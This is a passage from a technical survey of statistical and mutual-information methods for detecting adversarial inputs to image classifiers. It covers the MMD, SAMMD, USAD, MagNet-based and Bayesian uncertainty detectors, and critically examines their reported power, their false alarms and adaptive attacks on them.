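
For each attack, Grosse and colleagues looked for the smallest batch size at which the test flagged the batch in all 200 repetitions. The test accepted clean batches about 95% of the time, as expected.

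| Adversarial inputs needed | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine attack | Decision tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | more than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | no result | 50 |

The decision tree attack was the exception on MNIST because it changed only one pixel on average. The MMD between attacked and training images was 0.100, no higher than the 0.105 for unaltered images. FGSM at a budget of 0.275 raised the MMD to 0.603. Mirroring the digits, which is not an attack, also raised it to 0.306, more than FGSM did at a budget of 0.07.

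The DREBIN results are weaker evidence than they look, because DREBIN's features are binary, each recording whether an application has a given property, while FGSM and the support vector machine attack produce values between 0 and 1. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs are easy to recognise. The MNIST budget of 0.275 is also almost nine times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

They then tried to shrink the batch by running a separate test for each class. On MNIST, detecting JSMA then took 50 images instead of 100, and 50 also became enough to detect the decision tree attack. However, their table shows these gains only when the images are grouped by their original class, which a defender does not know. When the images were grouped by the model's predicted class, detecting JSMA still took 100 images, and 500 were not enough for the decision tree attack.

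### Features from the classifier

Carlini and Wagner found that the same test failed on CIFAR-10. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment with six attacks and confirmed the failure. They argued that clean and adversarial images do follow different distributions, and that the test failed because of how researchers had used the MMD. Their version, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), makes three changes.

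**A kernel on features.** A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all parts of an image alike, so it needs many images to find a difference confined to a few directions. SAMMD uses the activations φ(x) of the classifier's second-to-last layer, where Gao and colleagues found the largest MMD between clean and adversarial images. The kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − w)·s(x, y) + w]·q(x, y)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel that compares φ(x) with φ(y), q is a Gaussian kernel that compares the images themselves, and w is between 0 and 1. The factor q keeps the statistic sensitive to differences that the features do not reflect, so the statistic is zero only if the two distributions of images are identical.

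**Tuning for power.** Earlier tests fixed the kernel's bandwidth σ without checking whether it suited the data. For large samples, the estimate of MMD² varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about s₁/√n, where s₁ depends on the kernel. The chance of detection then depends mainly on √n·MMD²/s₁. The defender estimates MMD²/s₁ on part of the reference set and part of the batch, and chooses w and the two bandwidths to maximize it. A kernel tuned and tested on the same inputs would exaggerate the difference, so the test must use the remaining inputs, which leaves fewer queries for the test itself.

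**A threshold for dependent inputs.** Setting the test's threshold by ordinary shuffling assumes that the inputs are independent. An attacker who makes four adversarial versions of one photograph violates that assumption. Gao and colleagues measured the dependence within sets of 500 images and found it 13% to 14% higher in such adversarial data, at the largest perturbation budget, than in clean data. They replaced shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated from one input to the next.

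This change is not needed to control false alarms if clean queries are independent of each other. A false alarm involves only clean queries, so shuffling remains valid however the attacker produces adversarial ones. Zhou and colleagues returned to ordinary shuffling. But clean queries can also be dependent, for example when one user uploads many similar photographs.

Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, mostly using sets of 500 images. At perturbation limits from 6/255 to 20/255, it had higher power than the other valid tests they tried, including earlier ones that learned their own features. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one attacked. Two other tests, which applied the MMD to local intrinsic dimensionality and to Mahalanobis distances, were invalid because they flagged clean data far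 too often.

Gao and colleagues also attacked their own test, SAMMD. Ordinary PGD fooled the classifier on all the images. An attack that lowered the test's objective fooled the classifier on 89.08%, and one that also raised the classification loss fooled it on 61.34%. SAMMD still detected all three attacks. They argue that an attacker can only target a fixed version of the kernel, because the defender retunes the kernel on each batch.

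That argument is not fully convincing, because the tuning sets only three numbers and leaves the features unchanged. An attacker who made the features of a batch resemble those of clean images would gain against every setting. The success rates also cast doubt on how well the attack was optimised, since an attack that ignores the classifier should not fool it more often than one that also targets it.

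In *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues tried to strengthen adversarial defence by measuring distributional discrepancy. Zhou and colleagues group this method with SAMMD as detectors that apply the MMD to a classifier's internal features instead of to pixels, and say that both need fairly large batches.

### Variance discrepancy

Zhou and colleagues attribute the need for large batches to the statistic itself. In their plots, adversarial batches had clearly greater feature spread than clean ones, but the MMD values of the two groups largely overlapped. With enough data, the MMD would detect any difference between the distributions, including one in spread, but in a small batch it mostly detects a shift in the average. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), therefore measures spread directly.

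The spread V of a set is the average similarity of each input to itself minus the average similarity between different inputs. In their experiments the kernel is Gaussian and compares features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. An input's similarity to itself is then 1, so

V = 1 − (average similarity between different inputs)

Tightly clustered features give a small V, and scattered ones a large V. The variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference between the spread of the reference set and that of the batch:

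VD = (V_X − V_Y)²

Because of the square, the statistic responds whether an attack scatters the features or bunches them together.

The earlier reference set of 0, 1 and 2 has a spread of 1 − 0.449 = 0.551. A batch of −1, 1 and 3 has the same average but a spread of 0.910, so its variance discrepancy is 0.129. Its estimated MMD² is −0.29, which does not indicate a difference. The batch of 3, 4 and 5 had an MMD² of 0.70, but it has the same spread as the reference set, so its variance discrepancy is zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics do not target a shift in the average alone.

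### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The other statistic in USAD is based on how stable each image's features are under small random changes. Adversarial images often lie close to a decision boundary, so Zhou and colleagues expected their features to react differently from those of clean images. Other detectors apply this idea to single inputs.

The defender makes 200 copies of each image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to every pixel, and passes the copies through the network. The defender then reduces the number of features with principal component analysis and computes the covariance matrix of the 200 feature vectors. This matrix shows how much each feature varies under the noise and which features vary together. Its entries are small if the image's features are stable.

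Each image is now represented by a matrix Σ instead of a feature vector. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is the squared MMD between the matrices of the reference set and those of the batch. One of the two kernels that Zhou and colleagues use for comparing matrices is

ρ(Σ₁, Σ₂) = exp(−‖log Σ₁ − log Σ₂‖² / b²)

where log is the matrix logarithm, the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and b is a bandwidth. The logarithm makes relative changes in variability count, so a doubling from a low level matters as much as a doubling from a high one. The 200 passes through the network make this statistic more expensive to compute than the variance discrepancy.

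### Combining the two statistics

The two statistics have different scales, and they may be correlated. To combine them, the defender repeatedly draws pairs of clean sets, computes both statistics for each pair, and estimates their 2 × 2 covariance matrix S. If t is the vector (VD, PCD) for the reference set and the batch, the combined statistic is

T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t

T has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the two statistics are uncorrelated on clean data, T is the sum of their squares, each divided by its variance on clean data. If they are strongly correlated, S⁻¹ prevents the same evidence from counting twice. The defender obtains a threshold for T by shuffling, keeping S fixed.

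Zhou and colleagues prove that if the batch is clean, the probability of an alarm is at most α for VD, PCD and USAD. The proof formalises the ranking argument for shuffled values. For USAD, it also requires the defender to estimate S from clean images that are not used in the test. In the experiments, batches of 50 clean queries raised an alarm in 3.8% of tests with USAD, 6.0% with VD and 5.6% with PCD, close to the chosen α of 5%.

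The false-alarm guarantee applies to each batch separately, so a defender who tests 1,000 clean batches should expect up to about 50 false alarms. It also assumes that clean queries follow the same distribution as the reference set. For detection, Zhou and colleagues prove only that the test's power approaches 1 as the reference set and the batch grow together, provided that spread or covariance differs. Experiments are needed to determine how large the two sets must be.

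### Power against ordinary attacks

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network, and PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. Every image in the batch is adversarial. Besides SAMMD, the comparison includes three general-purpose tests, MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL, which combine the results of several kernels.

| Test power | 10 queries | 20 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 |
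| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With ten queries, USAD detected every adversarial batch and SAMMD fewer than a third of them. Variance discrepancy (VD) alone did as well as USAD, so the reason to add PCD, which takes more computation, comes from results on other networks. On a wider network, WideResNet-28, with the same attack and budget and 50 queries, VD had a power of 0.321, compared with 0.937 for PCD and 0.959 for USAD. Against FGSM on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the power of VD peaked at 0.811 at a budget of 3/255 and fell to 0.643 at 8/255, while PCD and USAD detected every batch. The fall in VD's power shows that a larger perturbation does not always change the spread more.

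Very small perturbations remain hard to detect. At a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, with 50 queries, USAD's power was 0.298 against AutoAttack and 0.219 against the basic iterative method. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, its power ranged from 0.135 to 0.748, depending on the attack.

Some features of the comparison favour USAD. Zhou and colleagues limited the multi-kernel tests to two kernels each, to match the two statistics in USAD, although those tests are designed to combine many. SAMMD uses part of each batch for tuning, which leaves very few images for the test itself when the batch has ten. The iterative attacks also took only five steps, compared with 20 in Mądry and colleagues' evaluation.

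Several published figures also disagree. For 50 fully adversarial queries in the same setting, MMDAgg has a power of 0.912 and MMD-FUSE 1.000 in the table of batch sizes, but 1.000 and 0.908 in the table of results for mixed batches. The two rows may have been swapped in the second table, because MMDAgg has the lower value again in a third. SAMMD's power in what appears to be the same setting is 0.832 in two tables and 0.562 in another. The gap at ten queries holds despite discrepancies of this size, but small differences between the competing tests are unreliable.

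### An adaptive attack on USAD

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers with full access to the classifier and the detector. The attack is a version of PGD that maximises

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) − T(X, {xᵢ + δᵢ})

where L is the classification loss and T is whichever statistic the attacker wants to evade. The attacker thus tries to make every image misclassified while keeping the whole set statistically close to clean images. The budget is again 4/255.

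| Test power | Ordinary PGD, 10 queries | Adaptive, 10 queries | Adaptive, 20 queries | Adaptive, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Under the attack, the power of variance discrepancy at ten queries fell from 1.000 to 0.186, less than half that of PCD. An attacker can apparently restore the normal spread of the features fairly easily while still fooling the classifier, but changing how each image responds to noise was harder. USAD kept a power of 0.818, higher than that of either component under its own adaptive attack, probably because the attacker had to suppress both signals at once.

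These figures are best read as upper limits on USAD's power against a determined attacker. The attack's objective subtracts the statistic once from a loss summed over all the images, without weighting either term. With a Gaussian kernel, variance discrepancy cannot exceed 1, whereas the summed loss grows with the number of images. An attacker who gave the statistic more weight, or took more steps, might evade the test more often. The evidence also comes from the detector's designers, and only an independent attack would show how much of the remaining power survives.

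### Batches that are mostly clean

An attacker can also hide adversarial images among clean ones, or share a service with many honest users. Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into batches of 50 and repeated the test with ordinary PGD at 4/255.

| Share of clean queries | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 |
| PCD | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 |
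| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 |

When 80% of queries are clean, ten of the 50 images are adversarial. At this level, SAMMD and PCD raised alarms about as often as they would on clean batches. USAD's power was 0.350, less than half the 0.778 of variance discrepancy alone, because PCD contributes mostly noise to the combined statistic. PCD is the component that best resists the adaptive attack, but it performs worst when most of the batch is clean.

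Mixing adversarial queries with clean ones makes them much harder to detect with MMD, because MMD measures the distance between average vectors. If a share a of the queries is adversarial, the batch average moves a fraction a of the way from the clean average to the adversarial one, so MMD² is multiplied by a². The values that shuffling produces on clean data shrink in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows. Keeping the same ratio of signal to noise therefore requires n·a² to stay constant, so halving the adversarial share requires about four times as many samples. The same rule holds approximately for variance discrepancy when a is small, since the difference in spread is then proportional to a and the statistic squares it.

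The measured power fits this rule when 20% of the images are clean, but not when 40% are. With 20% clean images, a batch of 50 should be as informative as a fully adversarial batch of 32, since 50 × 0.8² = 32. PCD's power was 0.952, close to the 0.958 it reached with 30 adversarial images. With 40% clean images, the batch should be equivalent to 18 adversarial images, but PCD's power was only 0.356, compared with 0.828 for 20. The rule is a large-sample approximation and can overestimate power for small batches.

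Variance discrepancy reached a power of 0.778 when one query in five was adversarial. By this rough estimate, if only one in 50 were adversarial, the same power would require about 5,000 queries, 100 times as many. The classifier would by then have processed about 100 adversarial images.

### From a flagged batch to a single input

An alarm does not identify which inputs are adversarial, so an operator has to act on the whole batch by slowing down the source of the queries, sending them to a person for inspection, or running a more compute-intensive detector on each one. Rejecting the batch would also reject its clean images, which are the majority in a diluted attack.

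In some applications, it is enough to test the batch as a whole. Gao and colleagues describe a company that buys labelled data from many annotators, where a competitor may have bribed some of them to insert adversarial images. The company can test each annotator's batch and discard any that fail, without identifying which images were altered.

Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the inputs in a flagged batch by how much each contributes to the statistic. With a Gaussian kernel, query j adds the following amount to the spread of a batch of m queries:

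vⱼ = (1 − average similarity of query j to the other queries) / m

If the batch is more scattered than the reference set, the queries least like the others contribute most to the alarm. If it is less scattered, this order reverses. PCD can be divided among the queries in a similar way.

An inspector can start with the highest-ranked inputs, but the ranking doesn't guarantee that they are adversarial. An unusual clean photograph also has little in common with the rest of a batch, so it can rank above an adversarial image whose features look ordinary. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to batches, and Zhou and colleagues leave a formal analysis of individual inputs to future work.

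## Mutual information as a sign of attack

Mutual information measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, such as a network's input and one of its layers, or a prediction and the weights that produced it. Detectors based on mutual information assume that an attack disturbs a dependence that holds for clean inputs.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable Y measures how uncertain its value is:

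H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible values y

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable that takes one value with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 has 0.47 bits, and a variable with only one possible value has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|W) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once W is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

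I(W;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|W) = H(W) + H(Y) − H(W,Y)

Here H(W,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If W and Y are fair coins that agree 90% of the time, knowing W reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent, and for discrete variables it cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

Mutual information is the average of log[p(w,y) / (p(w)p(y))], the logarithm of a density ratio. The ratio compares the joint distribution of W and Y with the one they would have if they were independent, so methods for estimating density ratios can also estimate mutual information.

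These definitions apply to random variables, but a single image is a fixed value. An ordinary classifier gives the same output each time it processes the same image, so the output has zero entropy and zero mutual information with any other variable, whether the image is clean or adversarial. A detector for single inputs therefore needs a source of randomness. Published detectors have used the classifier's output probabilities, a population of training images, or uncertainty about the network's weights.

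### Predictions before and after reconstruction

*On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) adds a mutual information detector to MagNet, an existing defence. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder learns only from clean images, so it should rebuild clean images well and make altered images more like clean ones. MagNet rejects inputs that differ too much from their reconstructions and classifies the reconstructions of the rest.

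Let f(X) be the classifier's probabilities for an input X, and f(E(X)) its probabilities for the reconstruction E(X). Hsu and colleagues treat f(X) as the distribution of a random class W, and f(E(X)) as the distribution of a random class Y. They expect the mutual information between W and Y to be high if the image is clean and low if it is adversarial.

The mutual information also depends on how W and Y vary together, which the two sets of probabilities do not determine. To estimate this, Hsu and colleagues trained a conditional generator, a network that takes the code of an image and a class label and produces an image of that class. For each class w, the generator makes an image from the code of X. They used the probability that the classifier assigns to class y on this image as p(y|w), and computed H(Y|W) from these values.

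This construction has a problem when the classifier is confident. If the classifier assigns 99% probability to one class and 1% to another, the entropy of W is only 0.08 bits, and the mutual information cannot be higher than that. Digit classifiers are usually at least this confident on clean images, so clean images should have almost no mutual information, contrary to the hypothesis. The estimate can even be negative, unlike true mutual information, because H(Y) comes from the reconstruction while H(Y|W) comes from the generated images.

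Hsu and colleagues do not threshold the mutual information itself but a normalised quantity that they call the Jaccard distance:

J = 1 − d / H(W,Y), where d = H(W) + H(Y) − 2·I(W;Y)

Since H(W,Y) = H(W) + H(Y) − I(W;Y), d equals H(W,Y) − I(W;Y). Substituting this gives

J = 1 − [H(W,Y) − I(W;Y)] / H(W,Y) = I(W;Y) / H(W,Y)

So J grows as the two predictions become more dependent, but the paper describes a large J as a sign that they differ, and its rule flags an input if J reaches the threshold. Suppose H(W) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. If W and Y share 0.8 bits, J is 0.67, and if they share 0.1 bits, J is 0.05. The rule as written would flag the first input, whose predictions are closely related, before the second. The ratio d / H(W,Y) does grow as the predictions diverge, so the "1 −" is probably a slip in the formula. The paper does not make clear which formula produced the results.

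Hsu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute pixel changes. EAD has two versions, which differ in how they choose the final image from the successful ones. All the attacks were oblivious. Hsu and colleagues set the threshold so that the mutual information detector flagged five of 1,000 clean validation images (0.5%).

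The scores below are the share of adversarial images that the defence either detected or classified correctly after reconstruction, so they are not detection rates. The margin κ controls how confidently the classifier gives the wrong answer.

| Images and attack | Margin κ | MagNet alone | With mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 15 | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, EAD, elastic-net rule | 10 | 11.7% | 44.0% |
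| MNIST, EAD, L1 rule | 15 | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| MNIST, EAD, elastic-net rule | 40 | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 20 | 48.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, EAD, elastic-net rule | 10 | 26.4% | 29.4% |

The largest gain was 32.3 percentage points on MNIST, but more than half of the adversarial images in that test still got past the defence. On CIFAR-10 the gain never exceeded 3.8 points. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the detector depends on the quality of the generator, which produced much better digits than colour photographs. Compared with MagNet alone, accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.13% to 98.63% on MNIST and from 83.33% to 83.18% on CIFAR-10.

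### Mutual information as a training objective

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks with Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Gao, Wang and colleagues use mutual information only to train their detector, MIAED. At test time, MIAED compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second network, which works from an encoding of the image meant to be insensitive to small changes.

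An encoder turns each image x into a code z. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 the code has 64 values. During training, images vary at random, so the mutual information between image and code is well defined. A high value means that the code distinguishes images from one another. To estimate it, Gao and colleagues start from a known lower bound:

I(X;Z) ≥ E_joint[T(x,z)] − log E_product[exp T(x,z)]

Here T is a neural network that scores an image-code pair. The first average is over images paired with their own codes, and the second is over images paired with independently drawn codes. Any T gives a valid bound if the averages are exact, and training T to maximise the right-hand side tightens it. The bound equals the mutual information when T is the logarithm of the density ratio between matched and mismatched pairs, up to a constant.

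For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, agreement is 1.8 times as common as it would be if the coins were independent, and disagreement is 0.2 times as common. If T is the natural logarithm of each outcome's ratio, the bound equals the full 0.53 bits. A cruder T, with 0.5 for agreement and −0.5 for disagreement, gives only 0.40 bits.

Gao and colleagues then replace the bound, because they want to increase the mutual information and do not need its value. In the replacement, T outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training maximises

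E_joint[log T(x,z)] + E_product[log(1 − T(x,z))]

This is the ordinary cross-entropy objective for a classifier that separates matched pairs from mismatched ones. In practice, T takes the encoder's features of an image as input instead of its pixels. One version uses the whole feature map, and another averages over its locations.

The rest of the pipeline works as follows:

1. A decoder rebuilds the image from the code, and also from the code with random noise added. The training loss penalises differences between the two reconstructions, to make the code robust to small changes.
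2. A further network pushes the distribution of codes towards a chosen one.
3. After training, the defender discards the decoder and trains a small classifier on the codes, with the same classes as the protected classifier.
4. For each new input, the defender compares the two classifiers' predictions and flags the input if they disagree.

No step uses adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues tested MIAED only on images whose clean and noisy versions the protected classifier labelled correctly and whose adversarial version it mislabelled. The false positive rates below therefore cover both clean and noisy images. The PGD attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

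| Detector on CIFAR-10 | PGD: true positives | PGD: false positives | Carlini-Wagner: true positives | Carlini-Wagner: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading middle layers, trained on PGD | 90.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| LID, trained on PGD | 70.6% | 17.8% | 22.9% | 17.9% |
| MIAED's autoencoder without the added objectives | 85.8% | 27.4% | 87.6% | 27.0% |
| MIAED | 88.4% | 26.4% | 90.1% | 26.0% |

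The detectors trained on PGD largely failed on the Carlini-Wagner attack, while MIAED performed about equally well on both attacks. But MIAED wrongly flagged about a quarter of the non-adversarial images. Gao and colleagues attribute false alarms partly to the small classifier, which is 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the original. Any clean image that only the small classifier misclassifies causes a false alarm.

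More classes make such disagreements more frequent. On the full ImageNet dataset with a VGG16 classifier, MIAED caught 98.9% of PGD images and had an overall accuracy of 80.5%. The test gave adversarial and non-adversarial images equal weight, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 38% of the non-adversarial ones. Disagreement also partly explains the high detection rate, since two classifiers choosing among 1,000 classes rarely make the same mistake.

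Mutual information helps modestly. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the complete method flagged 2.6 percentage points more of the adversarial images than the plain autoencoder did, and 1.0 point fewer of the other images. This gain includes the effect of shaping the code distribution. In a separate test on MNIST under FGSM, the two mutual information objectives raised accuracy from 84.2% to 90.4%, and shaping the distribution then raised it to 95.3%.

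Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows MIAED. The attack computes a weighted sum of the logits of the protected classifier and MIAED's own classifier, then changes the image to raise the loss of this combined prediction. They report in charts that MIAED's classifier kept high accuracy and the detector remained effective.

Evasion requires the protected classifier and MIAED's classifier to choose the same wrong class, but this attack pursues that only indirectly, by raising their combined loss. The loss can rise a long way through errors in the protected classifier alone, which leaves MIAED's classifier correct and the input detected. A more direct attack would push both networks towards a chosen wrong class and stop only when both had reached it. The reported robustness is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks designed for this detector.

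### Uncertainty about the network's weights

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, make the weights random. In a Bayesian neural network, training produces a probability distribution over weights ω instead of a single set. For a fixed input x and training data D, the mutual information between the weights and the predicted class y is

I(ω;y | D,x) = H[p(y|x,D)] − E[H(p(y|x,ω))]

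The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is large if each set of weights gives a confident answer but different sets give different answers.

Smith and Gal approximate random weights with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units on each pass through the network. Suppose two passes give two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, and each pass has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction and each pass have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

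A model can be uncertain because it had too little data to settle its weights (epistemic uncertainty) or because the input itself is ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 (aleatoric uncertainty). If adversarial examples lie away from natural images, they should cause epistemic uncertainty. A detector that thresholds total entropy would also flag ambiguous clean images, but one based on mutual information should not.

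Feinman and colleagues had earlier used the variance of predictions under dropout. Smith and Gal show that this variance, summed over classes, is the leading term in an expansion of the mutual information. In the first case above, the summed variance is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

But mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. An attack that makes the network confidently wrong on nearly every pass lowers both, even if the attacker never considers uncertainty. Smith and Gal mapped a network's uncertainty over digit images and found regions where it was confident about meaningless images. Combining several dropout networks removed some of these regions.

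A more realistic test used photographs of cats and dogs, a pretrained ResNet with dropout before its new final layer, and 20 passes per image. The non-adversarial images included clean images and images with random noise. The momentum attack, an iterative gradient attack, carries part of each step's direction into the next.

| Attack | Budget, in pixel steps | AUC, mutual information | AUC, entropy |
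|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.728 | 0.071 |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.657 | 0.048 |
| Single-step gradient | 5 | 0.557 | 0.426 |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.708 | 0.069 |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.661 | 0.053 |
| Single-step gradient | 10 | 0.529 | 0.480 |

Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information gives a useful AUC, but the entropy figures are also informative. An AUC of 0.071 means that the network was almost always less uncertain about adversarial images than about the others, so a detector that flagged low entropy would have an AUC of 0.929. However, an attacker could easily evade such a detector by stopping before the network became so confident.

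In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found three errors in the published code behind the modest results for mutual information: the code leaked statistics between images in a batch at test time, cropped the noisy images incorrectly, and applied the softmax function twice. As a result, the network tended to accept noisy images and reject clean and adversarial ones, which made the detector look better than it was. After they corrected the code, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

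Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) reported in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* that Bayesian networks are uncertain about adversarial images, much as they are about random noise. Feng and colleagues object that this evidence came only from weak single-step attacks on MNIST.

They also ran new experiments with four ways of approximating the distribution over weights. Half the test images were adversarial, and the network declined to classify those with the highest total entropy. Averaged over all rejection rates, accuracy on the remaining images would be 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for the worst possible one. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the three methods tested scored between 19.8% and 22.9% because they rejected clean images first, although PGD had targeted only the classification.

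The failure was not uniform. On MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still scored 63.2% under PGD and 60.2% when the attack also lowered uncertainty. It was the most accurate of the four methods but is impractical for large networks. These experiments used total entropy, so the direct evidence against mutual information comes from the corrected cats-and-dogs test. However, mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, so it must also be low when total entropy is low.

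### Information between layers

Another approach is to look for a change in how information moves through the network. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on MNIST and larger ones on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs. After each pass through the training data, they fed the network 5,000 clean or adversarial images. For each of five layers, they then estimated I(T;X) and I(T;Y), the mutual information between the layer's output T and, respectively, the input X and the correct label Y.

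Computing I(T;X) directly fails for an ordinary network. The input fixes the output exactly, and for continuous values an exact answer carries infinite information. Zhang and colleagues used two workarounds. One divides the range of activations into bins and counts how many examples fall into each combination of bins. The other adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the activations for the purpose of the estimate and computes

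Î(T;X) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log[ (1/N) Σₖ exp(−‖tⱼ − tₖ‖² / 2γσ²) ]

where t₁ to t_N are the activations for N images. Setting γ = 4 gives a lower bound and γ = 1 an upper bound. A similar calculation within each class gives I(T;Y).

The mutual information estimates for clean and adversarial images were nearly equal. In any given network and layer, they also followed almost the same trend over training, though that trend varied across networks and layers. This held for both normal training and training on adversarial examples, although training on adversarial examples produced lower mutual information overall.

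Zhang and colleagues compared trends over whole sets of images and did not test a detector, so they could have missed a small but consistent difference. Their formula depends only on distances between activations and gives a larger value when activations are more scattered. Variance discrepancy in USAD measures almost the same property, and it detected many adversarial batches. The layer, the network and the size of the noise could affect whether the difference shows.

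Estimates of the information between an image and the network's output gave a similarly weak signal. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial images share less information with their outputs than clean images do. They then estimated separately the information about the original image and the information about the perturbation. Adversarial images had less of the first and more of the second, as expected, but the differences were small until they trained the estimators to give clean and adversarial images different values. This training turns an estimator into a supervised detector, whose score need not correspond to mutual information. Their goal was to train more robust classifiers, not to detect attacks.

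Recent work on detection often refers to information flow without estimating mutual information. *NeuroTrace* (2026) represents each pass through a network as a graph of which units activated and how signals moved between them, and reports that detectors trained on these graphs generalise across types of attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) bases its detector on inconsistency between layers. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) uses the loops and clusters formed by a language model's activations to describe how they change from layer to layer, and finds significant differences between clean and adversarial inputs. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) uses mutual information, but in a theoretical argument that a successful attack makes the output depend mainly on the change in features.

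### Estimation in high dimensions

Mutual information is very hard to estimate for layers with many activations, which is one reason to avoid it. In the noise-based formula, each of the N examples has a distance of zero to itself, so the inner average is at least 1/N and the estimate cannot exceed log N. With 5,000 images, the limit is 12.3 bits, whatever the true value. Binning has the same limit because N examples can occupy at most N combinations of bins.

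Dividing the range of each of a layer's 64 activations into only two bins gives about 18 billion billion combinations, so 5,000 images could almost all fall into different ones. The mutual information estimate would then be close to its maximum of 12.3 bits (log₂ 5,000) for both clean and adversarial images, even if the two sets differed. Larger bins or more noise avoid this but also hide small changes, which may be the ones that reveal an attack.

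The second term of a neural estimator's bound, the average of exp T over mismatched pairs, is hard to estimate. If the true mutual information is 20 bits, matched pairs typically have a density ratio of about 2²⁰, and only about one in a million mismatched pairs resembles a matched pair. These rare pairs contribute most of the average, but a sample of 5,000 will usually contain none. The sample average is then too low, and the supposed lower bound can exceed the true mutual information.

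The estimates can also violate a property of true mutual information. Later layers receive the input only through earlier ones, so they cannot hold more information about it than earlier layers do. Zhang and colleagues report that their estimates did not always decline from layer to layer. The noise may be partly responsible, because adding the same amount to every layer removes more information from a layer with small activations than from one with large ones.

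Some researchers reduce the number of dimensions instead. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), which concerns recovering a language model's input from its output, estimates each layer's mutual information from 100 outputs, using nine selected dimensions and the distances between neighbouring samples. This makes the calculation feasible, but measuring activations one at a time can miss information that only a combination of them carries. Suppose two independent binary activations are each equally likely to be on or off, and a label is 1 only when exactly one of them is on. The two activations together determine the label, but neither shares any information with it alone.

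## Invariants of activations across layers

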